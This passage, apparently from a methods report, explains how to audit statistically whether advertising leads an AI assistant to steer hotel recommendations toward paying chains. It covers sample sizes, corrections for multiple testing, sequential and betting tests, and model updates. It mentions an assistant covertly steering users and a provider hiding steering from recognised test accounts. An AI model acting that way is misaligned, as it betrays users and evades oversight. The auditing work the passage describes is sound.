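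The 2026 review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes later experiments in which standard methods for making algorithms fairer often passed checks on single traits but failed for combinations of traits.

The equivalent in a loyalty audit is an assistant that steers only younger business travellers and older holidaymakers, by 10 points each. If the four combinations of age and purpose are equally common, younger travellers, older travellers, business travellers and holidaymakers each show an average bias of 5 points. The auditor would detect steering but probably conclude that it affects everyone equally.

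Checking combinations of traits takes relatively few trials because each answer counts towards many combinations. Kearns and colleagues show that the data needed grow with the number of traits rather than the much larger number of groups those traits define. For example, ten yes-or-no traits define 1,160 segments when taken one, two or three at a time. If each trait is split evenly and independently among users, the smallest segments each contain an eighth of all users. With a Bonferroni correction for all 1,160 segments, a random sample of 7,200 answers per arm, each from a different user, gives at least an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point bias in any given segment. The total is 14,400 answers, fewer than were needed to test the 20 separate segments.

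Combinations of all ten traits are harder to test because each covers only 0.1% of users. Kearns and colleagues avoid this problem by multiplying a group's difference from the average by its share of the population, then capping the result. A 10-point bias in 5% of users therefore counts the same as a 50-point bias in 1%. This suits a limit on total harm but not a duty of loyalty to each user, since a large bias affecting a small group can fall under the cap.

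Finding the worst-treated group becomes difficult when users have many traits. Kearns and colleagues proved that it is as hard as a learning problem that no known algorithm solves efficiently in every case, though ordinary machine learning often works in practice. An auditor could train a simple model to predict from users' traits where ads change the recommendation most, then treat the users it identifies as a suspected segment. The auditor must then test that segment on new answers, because in any set of answers someone can define a group after the fact for whom the assistant looks biased, such as everyone who happened to get the advertised hotel.

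### Two audits of targeted advertising

Researchers studying online ads have faced the same problem. For *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2014), Datta, Tschantz and Datta built AdFisher, a tool that controls simulated users' browsers. They ran 21 experiments with 17,370 simulated users and collected more than 600,000 ads from Google.

AdFisher trains a classifier instead of testing each ad separately. The classifier is a program that predicts which arm a simulated user belonged to from the ads that user saw. AdFisher then tests it on users left out of the training. If the predictions are right more often than chance allows, the two arms must have received different ads. The software may look for thousands of patterns in the training data, but it runs only one test on the left-out users.

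In a May 2014 experiment, the researchers set the gender on Google's settings page to male for 500 simulated users and to female for another 500, then had them all visit job websites. A classifier trained on 900 of the users correctly predicted the gender setting of 93% of the other 100. The strongest signs of a male user were two ads for a coaching service for "$200k+" jobs, which Google showed 1,852 times to male users and 318 times to female users. The result remained highly significant after Holm's correction for the five gender experiments.

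A repeat in July found no significant difference (p = 0.20), but the coaching ads had dropped from 2,170 appearances to 48, all of which went to men. Because the advertising had changed, the May result was probably not a false alarm. To avoid this ambiguity, a loyalty auditor should collect the confirmation sample at the same time as the first one, or very soon after.

AdFisher's test shows that the ads differ between the arms but doesn't test which ads are responsible. In *Sunlight* (2015), Lecuyer, Spahn and colleagues presented a system that does. They wrote more than 300 emails on topics such as debt, religion and health, and gave each of 119 Gmail accounts a 20% chance of receiving each email. Every account could help test every email, much as one answer can help test many overlapping segments. Sunlight used some accounts to form hypotheses about which emails an ad targeted, and the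 rest to test those hypotheses.

Over 33 days the researchers collected 19,543 different ads in Gmail and classified 2,890 of them as targeted. In a second study, of ads on websites, they classified 931 of 19,807 as targeted. They used the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction in both studies.

Their website data show how much the choice of correction matters as an audit grows. The table gives the share of hypotheses with a p-value below 5%:

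| Ads collected | No correction | Benjamini-Yekutieli | Holm |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 4,900 | 88% | 74% | 61% |
| About 19,800 | 75% | 46% | 21% |

In the Gmail data, testing fewer, better hypotheses increased the number of significant results after Holm's correction by 80%. One method of forming hypotheses produced 3,282, of which 836 had p-values below 5% before correction. A more selective method produced 928, of which 486 had p-values below 5% before correction.

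Some ads appeared too rarely to pass any strict test. If an ad appears in only three of the test accounts, and all three contain the suspected email, the p-value is 0.2³, or 0.008. That is too high to remain significant after correction for thousands of tests. A loyalty auditor with only a few answers from a segment has the same problem, even if the steering is strong.

### Why the largest bias is usually overstated

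Chance probably inflated the largest bias measured in any segment. If an auditor collects 291 answers per arm in each of 20 segments and the assistant steers nobody, the largest of the 20 measured biases towards the chain will still average about 6 percentage points.

Real biases also tend to be overestimated when they reach significance. Suppose the assistant steers one of the 20 segments by 5 points, and the auditor collects 553 answers per arm in each segment. With a Bonferroni correction, a measured bias has to reach about 7.6 points to be significant. The measured bias in the steered segment reaches that threshold only 15% of the time, and when it does, it averages 8.9 points, almost twice the true bias.

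Correction makes this problem worse. With the ordinary 5% cut-off, significant estimates of the same bias would average only 6.9 points. More trials help, because higher power reduces the exaggeration. The same audit detects a true 10-point bias 80% of the time, and its significant estimates of that bias average 10.9 points.

A second sample removes the exaggeration. The auditor picks the suspicious segment from the first sample, asks new questions from new accounts with the same profile, and reports only the bias measured in the new answers. The auditor did not use these answers to choose the segment, so the choice does not exaggerate their average. Confirming ten suspected biases of 10 points each, with a Bonferroni correction for ten tests, takes 9,860 answers.

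The size of the second sample should depend on the smallest bias of interest, not on the first estimate. An auditor who relied on the 8.9-point estimate would collect only 363 answers per arm. If the true bias is 5 points, a test of that size would miss it 63% of the time, and the auditor might dismiss a real bias as a false alarm. Planning for a 5-point bias requires 1,091 answers per arm.

A second sample can't help if the auditor changes the analysis until it gives the desired result. Before collecting any answers, the auditor should publish a plan that lists the brands, segments, questions, scoring rules, statistical test and correction for multiple comparisons. The plan should also specify when to stop collecting answers, because repeatedly testing a growing sample produces extra false alarms.

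### Does strict correction favour the company?

A critic could object that strict correction benefits companies that are hard to audit. The more segments a company can tell apart, the more tests the auditor has to run, and the stronger the evidence has to be for each one. An auditor who tests every segment and corrects for all those tests could therefore miss a bias that a less careful auditor would have reported.

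The objection holds when the auditor can't collect more answers. With 291 trials per arm, a Bonferroni correction for 10,000 tests lowers the chance of detecting a 10-point bias from 80% to 4%. Users then bear almost all the risk of error, because the audit is far more likely to miss a bias of this size than to accuse the company falsely.

But dropping the correction would serve users poorly, because an auditor who published 500 false alarms would accuse honest hotel chains and give the company an easy reason to dismiss the real findings. How strict the correction should be depends on how the auditor will use the results. Holm's method is appropriate for a public accusation, because one false charge can do serious damage. If the auditor only wants leads to test on a second sample, the Benjamini-Hochberg method is better, perhaps with a false discovery rate of 10% or 20%, since the second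 sample will rule out most of the false leads.

The auditor can also divide the 5% in a Bonferroni correction unequally, giving a larger share to the most plausible hypotheses. If the plan assigns a total of 4% to five main hypotheses and 1% to the other 9,995, each main hypothesis needs 452 trials per arm to detect a 10-point bias, instead of the 1,082 needed with an equal split. Each of the others needs 1,217. The auditor has to choose the five in advance, or the guarantee no longer holds.

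A regulator could go further and require the company to show that no segment has a bias of 10 points or more towards the advertiser. The company would have to pass an equivalence test in every segment, with no correction for multiple testing because a single failure would defeat the claim. With 20 segments, it would need 495 trials per arm in each segment for an unbiased assistant to have an 80% chance of passing every test. That is 19,800 answers in total, slightly fewer than the 22,120 an outside auditor needs to find one steered segment, and the company can collect them far more easily.

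## Planning a complete audit

Suppose an auditor wants to find out whether ads lead an assistant to recommend a hotel chain more often to any of 20 user segments. The chain appears in 20% of honest answers and the smallest effect of interest is 5 percentage points. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a bias of that size in any one segment.

### From 1,091 trials to 154,000 answers

The calculation starts with a single comparison and adds one complication at a time:

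| Step | Calculation | Trials per arm in each segment |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison | 7.85 × 0.3475 / 0.05² | 1,091 |
| Bonferroni correction for 20 segments | 14.94 × 0.3475 / 0.05² | 2,077 |
| Design effect of 1.5 | 2,077 × 1.5 | 3,116 |
| Scorer with 95% sensitivity and specificity | 3,116 / 0.9² | about 3,850 |

The Bonferroni correction lowers each test's false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.25%. That moves the cut-off from 1.96 to 3.02 standard errors, so the constant in the formula rises from 7.85 to (3.02 + 0.84)², or about 14.94.

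If an audit collects 11 answers from each account, and answers from the same account have a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 10 × 0.05 = 1.5. If the scorer has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, its errors reduce the measured bias from 5 points to 5 × (0.95 + 0.95 − 1) = 4.5 points.

With two arms and 20 segments, the audit needs 3,850 answers per arm in each segment, or 154,000 in total. At 11 answers per account, that requires 14,000 accounts, which is probably a bigger obstacle than the number of answers. Lurie and colleagues' audit of ChatGPT's ads had 91 accounts.

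The smallest effect of interest has the most influence on the total, followed by the design effect, which is hard to guess before a pilot:

| Smallest effect | Design effect 1 | Design effect 1.5 | Design effect 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 27,000 | 41,000 | 82,000 |
| 5 points | 103,000 | 154,000 | 308,000 |
| 2 points | 612,000 | 917,000 | 1.8 million |

An auditor needs about six times as many answers to detect a 2-point bias in every segment as to detect a 5-point bias. Asking 41 questions from each account instead of 11 would reduce the number of accounts from 14,000 to about 7,500, but it would raise the design effect to 3 and double the number of answers needed.

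### Checking the plan by simulation

The last step in the calculation accounts only for how scoring errors shrink the measured bias. The errors also add noise, which raises the number of trials needed, and make answers from the same account look less alike, which lowers it. If the errors are independent, these two effects nearly cancel, and the full calculation gives about 3,820 trials per arm. But the errors may not be independent, because a judge that misreads one user's phrasing may misread it every time. If scored answers from the same account are still correlated at 0.05, the audit needs about 4,170 trials per arm, and the planned 3,850 would give it 76% power instead of 80%.

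A simulation can handle such details without a new formula for each. The auditor writes a program that generates 14,000 accounts, each with its own recommendation rate, averaging 20%. In one segment, the program raises the rate by 5 percentage points for accounts with ads on. It then draws 11 answers per account, changes some of the scores to simulate the judge's mistakes, and runs the planned statistical test. After 10,000 simulated audits, the share that detected the bias estimates the power to within about 1 percentage point.

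The auditor should also run the simulation with no steering in any segment. If more than 5% of those simulated audits report a bias, the planned test produces too many false positives. The simulation has to use the same test that the auditor will use on the real answers. Żatuchin makes this point about mixed models, for which the standard power formulas don't work well.

A simulation's results depend on its assumptions about the assistant, so the auditor should estimate the rates and correlations from a pilot. The auditor should also publish the code. The first version of Żatuchin's paper reported power values that no code in the project computed, and the second version replaced them with results from a new simulation.

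### Screening first and confirming later

Most of the 154,000 answers would come from segments that the company probably doesn't steer. In a two-stage design, the auditor first screens every segment with a smaller sample and a lenient cut-off, then collects new answers only from the suspicious ones.

If the screen flags a segment when its measured bias towards the advertiser exceeds 0.84 standard errors, it will flag 20% of unbiased segments by chance. Flagging 90% of segments with a 5-point bias then takes about 1,160 answers per arm in each segment, or 46,400 in all.

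If the assistant steers one of the 20 segments, the screen flags an average of 0.9 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.7 segments. The second stage uses only new answers, so the auditor has to correct for multiple testing only across the flagged segments. If five are flagged, 89% power requires about 3,710 answers per arm in each segment. The second stage adds about 35,000 answers on average, bringing the total to roughly 81,000, a little over half of the single-stage total. The chance of detecting the steered segment is still 0.90 × 0.89, or 80%.

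The screen misses one in ten segments with a 5-point bias, and the auditor never returns to them. The audit also measures the segments it drops less precisely. If a dropped segment shows no difference between the arms, its 95% interval extends to about 4.4 points after the screen, compared with 2.4 points in the single-stage audit. The auditor therefore can't rule out a bias much smaller than 5 points in that segment.

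Steering can also stop between the two stages, for example if the chain ends its advertising campaign. The second sample would then fail to confirm a bias that was real when the auditor first measured it.

The savings disappear when steering is widespread. If the assistant steered all 20 segments by 5 points, the screen would flag about 18 of them and the whole audit would take roughly 211,000 answers. An auditor should therefore first pool the screen's answers from all users and test them together. If that test finds a bias, confirming it in a few segments may be enough.

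### Looking at results as they arrive

An auditor who collects answers for weeks will want to look at the results before the end. Stopping as soon as they become significant would save money, but it raises the false-alarm rate. The measured difference drifts up and down by chance as answers come in, so each extra look makes it more likely that the auditor will stop at a high point, before the difference falls back.

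With five equally spaced looks, each at the 5% level, an unbiased assistant sets off a false alarm 14.2% of the time, according to the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis*. With 100 looks the figure is 37.4%, and with 1,000 it is 53%. (Five independent tests would give 23%. The rate is lower here because each look includes all the earlier answers.)

#### Group-sequential limits

Medical researchers solved this problem decades ago with group-sequential designs, which set a stricter limit on the p-value at each planned look. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* gives the limits for five looks and an overall false-alarm rate of 5%:

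| Look | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0158 | 0.000005 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.0158 | 0.0013 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.0158 | 0.0085 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.0158 | 0.0228 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.0158 | 0.0417 | 0.05 |

(The Haybittle-Peto limits keep the overall rate only approximately at 5%.)

Pocock's limits make it easier to stop early but require a larger maximum sample. O'Brien and Fleming's allow an early stop only for an overwhelming result, and in return the last look is almost an ordinary test. With three looks and 90% power, the sample sizes compare as follows with a test that looks only once:

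| | Maximum | Average if the bias exists | Average if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocock | 115% | 72% | 114% |
| O'Brien-Fleming | 102% | 80% | 101% |

These figures are less favorable for an audit of 20 segments. If the assistant steers only one segment, the other 19 will nearly always run to the maximum number of answers. O'Brien and Fleming's limits would then leave the total about the same, and Pocock's would raise it by about 12%. Such an audit saves answers by stopping early on segments that look clean, as the two-stage design does.

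An auditor who looks at the data several times and tests several segments has to correct for both. In the 20-segment plan, each segment gets a significance level of 0.25%, which the auditor then divides among the looks.

Data collection rarely runs to schedule, for instance because the company suspends some accounts. With a method called alpha spending, the auditor decides in advance how much of the false-alarm rate to use up as the sample grows, then calculates the limit for each look at the data when that look takes place. The number and timing of the looks can change, as long as the changes don't depend on the results.

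Early stopping also exaggerates the bias. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* describes a simulation with ten looks at the data and a true effect of 0.35 standard deviations. The average estimate among the significant trials was 0.53. An auditor who stops early and wants to report how much users lose should measure that loss on a fresh sample.

### Testing by betting

Group-sequential limits suit an auditor who checks the results a few times. An auditor who wants to check after every answer can use a method that works like a series of bets. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) developed this method in *Auditing Fairness by Betting* for algorithms that make decisions about people.

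The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and bets that ads favour the chain. For each bet, the auditor asks the same question from two matching accounts, after tossing a coin to decide which has ads on. Chugg and colleagues multiply the money by

1 + λ × (result with ads on − result with ads off)

where a result is 1 if the answer recommends the chain and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the share of the money at stake. With λ = 0.2, the first five pairs might go like this:

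| Pair | Chain recommended | Multiplier | Betting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only with ads on | 1.2 | 1.20 |
| 2 | In neither answer | 1 | 1.20 |
| 3 | Only with ads on | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| 4 | Only with ads off | 0.8 | 1.15 |
| 5 | Only with ads on | 1.2 | 1.38 |

If ads make no difference, wins and losses are equally likely and the average score stays at 1, however long the betting lasts. At most one auditor in 20 can then reach a score of 20, because if more than that turned a dollar into $20, the average would be above a dollar. An auditor who reports a bias as soon as the score reaches 20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, no matter when or how often they check. Reaching 20 here would take, for example, 32 wins and 12 losses.

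#### What the flexibility costs

If ads raise the chain's rate from 20% to 25% and the accounts differ in nothing else, 20% of pairs are wins and 15% are losses. The score grows fastest with a λ of (0.20 − 0.15) / (0.20 + 0.15), or 1/7, and reaches 20 after about 850 pairs on average. The number of pairs varies a lot between audits, and an 80% chance of reaching 20 takes about 1,200. An ordinary test for a bias in the advertiser's favour needs about 860 answers per arm if the auditor checks the results only once.

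The betting test therefore doesn't save trials when the bias is exactly as large as expected, but it does when the bias is larger. With a 10-point bias and the same λ, the score reaches 20 after an average of about 290 pairs, while the ordinary test would still use 860.

The auditor doesn't know the best λ in advance. Chugg and colleagues update it before each new result, using only the earlier ones, and let it become negative so that the test can also detect a bias against the chain. In experiments with data on credit, income and health insurance, they compared betting with an ordinary test repeated after each batch of data. Without a correction for repeated testing, the ordinary test was sometimes faster, but only with false-alarm rates above 50%. With a correction, it was usually slower than betting.

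With this method, the auditor can also ignore biases too small to matter. To tolerate a bias of up to 2 percentage points, the auditor subtracts 0.02 from the difference in each bet. If the true bias is 5 points, only 3 count toward the score, so the test takes roughly (5/3)², or 2.8, times as many trials.

The random draw that Chugg and colleagues allow seems unsuitable for a loyalty audit. If the money runs out before the score reaches 20, the auditor can make a single draw, which would give a final score of 8 a 40% chance of becoming a positive result. The draw keeps false alarms at 5%, but few auditors would want to accuse a company because of a chance outcome.

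When each account supplies several answers, the account is again the safe unit of analysis. Each bet should then cover all the answers from a pair of accounts, and its result should be the difference between the accounts' recommendation rates.

#### Betting on language models

*Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) used the method to audit resellers of language models. Customers can pay for a setting that makes a model reason longer before it answers, and a reseller can secretly lower it. The researchers sent each puzzle twice, once at the paid setting and once at a lower one, in random order. If the reseller treats both requests alike, either answer is equally likely to be better.

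The audits spread the starting money over many values of λ instead of choosing one. With an even spread between 0 and 1, six wins in a row give a score of 18.1 and seven give 31.9. The quickest audit took 14 requests, or seven pairs.

In a test with a reseller the researchers controlled, the method certified every honest service and 3.7% of the dishonest ones. Six of seven commercial resellers failed at least one audit. But some failures may reflect the method's limits, since it could certify only 20 of 27 models.

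Zhang and colleagues assume cheating until the evidence contradicts it, so a service that fails may be honest but hard to test. A loyalty audit by betting starts by assuming that ads have no effect, and a low score doesn't prove that they have none.

Other recent work extends the method to audits that change as they run. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) lets the auditor use the results so far to choose the next test and decide when to stop. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses past data on other models to pick the most informative questions. The auditor still has to give the other questions some chance of selection, because the permitted bets shrink when some questions are very unlikely to be selected.

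#### Betting on 20 segments at once

With 20 segments, the auditor can keep a separate score for each. A Bonferroni correction then raises the limit for each score from 20 to 20 × 20 = 400, which takes about twice as long to reach. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) compares this method with two ways of combining the scores.

Averaging the scores works well when few segments are biased. If one segment has a score of 500 and the other 19 have scores of 0.5, the average is 25.5, which exceeds 20, while the product is less than 0.001. But if all 20 segments have a score of 1.2, the average is 1.2 and the product is 38. Bharti and colleagues combine both methods in one test, which does nearly as well as the better of the two. Multiplying is valid only if the segments' results are independent. Neither averaging nor multiplying identifies the steered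 segment, but a single score above 400 does.

### Model updates and company experiments

The assistant can change during the audit. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 model services over more than four months, with 37 suspected changes found across 29 of the services. Two of the companies contacted declined to give details, and one of those two said it makes changes regularly.

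Suppose an auditor collects all the ads-off answers one week and all the ads-on answers the next. In between, an update raises the chain's honest rate from 20% to 23% for everyone. With 3,850 answers per arm, each segment has about a 25% chance of showing a significant bias. Across 20 segments, the auditor would almost certainly accuse an honest company.

If both arms run at the same time and have the same proportion of answers from after the update, the update affects them equally and the difference stays at zero. If 70% of the ads-on answers but only 50% of the ads-off answers came after the update, its 3-point shift would make the arms differ by 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 points. The simplest precaution is to ask each question in both arms within minutes of each other. Betting tests also remain valid through updates, provided that the two arms change together.

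The effect being tested can change over time. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same puzzles on the same model on four dates, the gap in accuracy between the two reasoning settings ranged from 7 to 26 percentage points. Running both arms at the same time gives a fair comparison for each date, but an audit in March may not describe the assistant in June. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that companies' own documents may also describe a different version from the one users get.

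A very short audit avoids most updates. *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) completed 37,000 runs in a single day. Its results can't show how much recommendations change over time, so a loyalty auditor might do better to repeat a smaller audit on several days.

Żatuchin recommends testing for drift by comparing results from different periods. One proposed measure, the Population Stability Index, adds up (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share) over all possible results. If the chain's rate rises from 20% to 25%, the index is only 0.014. Analysts commonly treat values below 0.1 as stable, so they would miss a drift as large as the smallest effect of interest. Drift checks are a useful supplement to simultaneous arms but can't replace them.

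#### When two accounts get different versions

Companies often introduce new models gradually. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 26 October 2026 tell paying users that they can select GPT-6.1 Terra as it reaches their account. Companies also run A/B tests, in which they change the service for a random group of users and compare them with other users. Two accounts can therefore get different answers at the same time for reasons unrelated to ads.

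Suppose a company tests a version that recommends the chain 20 points more often on 10% of accounts. In an audit with 25 accounts per arm, one arm might by chance have five accounts with this version and the other only one, which would make the arms differ by 3.2 points. With 350 accounts per arm, the typical difference from such an imbalance is less than half a point.

Duplicate accounts, like those Hannák and colleagues used, show how large this noise is. *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation* (2021) audited Amazon with 40 accounts, and each control account also had a duplicate.

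Twin accounts with ads off wouldn't reveal an experiment that covers only accounts with ads on. To detect such an experiment, the auditor still needs the comparison with a chain that doesn't advertise.

### Three kinds of access

The same plan gives different results depending on who carries it out:

| Access | Main advantage | Main blind spot | Whom to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with test accounts | Independent of the company | Steering that depends on real histories | The company, that the ads-off setting works and test accounts get normal treatment |
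| Panel of real users | Real histories and memories | Small segments and small biases | The participants, and the company's ads-off setting |
| Experiment run by the provider | Very small biases and segments | Steering that the switch doesn't turn off | The company, for nearly everything |

#### Test accounts and API prices

An outsider can use fewer than 14,000 accounts by testing each account in both arms, in random order. If the steering effect varies by 4 points between accounts, about 4,700 accounts and 103,000 answers are enough. Adding the two-stage design reduces this to roughly 2,500 accounts and 54,000 answers. Even that is a lot for an independent researcher, who may have to study fewer segments or accept a larger minimum detectable effect.

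Test accounts are also vulnerable to evasion. A company that recognized them could switch off steering for those accounts alone.

Answers are much easier to collect through the programming interface (API). OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, $2 and $10 for GPT-6 Sol, and $0.10 and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna. If a question takes 200 tokens and an answer 500, 154,000 answers cost about $4,200 with Astra, $830 with Sol and $42 with Luna. Long reasoning can multiply these costs because it counts as output, and each web search call has a separate fee, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

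However, the API bypasses the consumer app where the ads appear, so it is not suitable for testing OpenAI's pledge about ChatGPT. It is good for pilots, scoring answers and testing how models respond to an instruction about a sponsor.

#### What a panel costs

In a panel with the same two-stage design, about 2,500 people would each ask 11 questions with ads on and 11 with ads off. At two minutes per question and $20 an hour, their pay would come to about $37,000. If half dropped out, as in the field study by Wang and colleagues, the auditor would have to recruit about 5,000 people, all of them on plans that show ads.

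A panel of real customers can detect steering that depends on years of stored conversations, which invented accounts lack. It also makes evasion harder, since the company can't easily tell participants from other customers. But the auditor has to rely on participants to change their settings at the right time and return every answer unaltered. Browser software that does this automatically would reduce errors but give the auditor more access to private chats.

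#### Experiments run by the provider

The company can switch off its commercial system for a random share of users and compare their answers with everyone else's. With a million users in each arm and one answer from each, it could detect an average bias of about 0.16 points. In a segment that contains 1% of those users, it could detect a bias of about 1.6 points. No outsider could afford a test this large. If the company also records what users buy, it can measure how much money the commercial system costs them.

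The experiment can detect only the bias that the switch turns off. If the switch hides the ads but the model still receives information about advertisers, most of the possible steering would remain. Comparing answers with ads on and off also can't reveal a bias learned in training. To find that, the company would need a second model trained without any advertising data, which could be very expensive.

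The company could also run several experiments and publish the most flattering one. An outside auditor should therefore write the plan, choose the random assignment and receive the raw answers. The auditor could also secretly enrol some test accounts as a check. About 2,000 answers per arm would be enough for a single test in one segment to look for a 5-point bias that the company had failed to report.

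#### Access under European law

European law may soon help outside auditors. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026. Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can request internal data for research on systemic risks. Article 40(12) gives other researchers a right to data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. OpenAI must also submit to independent audits and publish a repository of its ads. The repository would help auditors choose which companies to test.

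None of this applies yet. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Out-Law News' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*.

The scope of the designation is also uncertain. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that it covers ChatGPT's retrieval of information but not its chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. On Stan's reading, researchers would have a stronger claim to data about hotel recommendations that came from a web search than about those the model produced from its training.

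Researchers would also have to show that steering is a systemic risk. They could argue that it is because consumer protection is among the rights the law tells companies to consider. But a right to existing data doesn't let researchers require a company to run an experiment. If OpenAI has never switched off its commercial system for a random group of users, its records contain no proper control group, and researchers would have to ask the company to create one.
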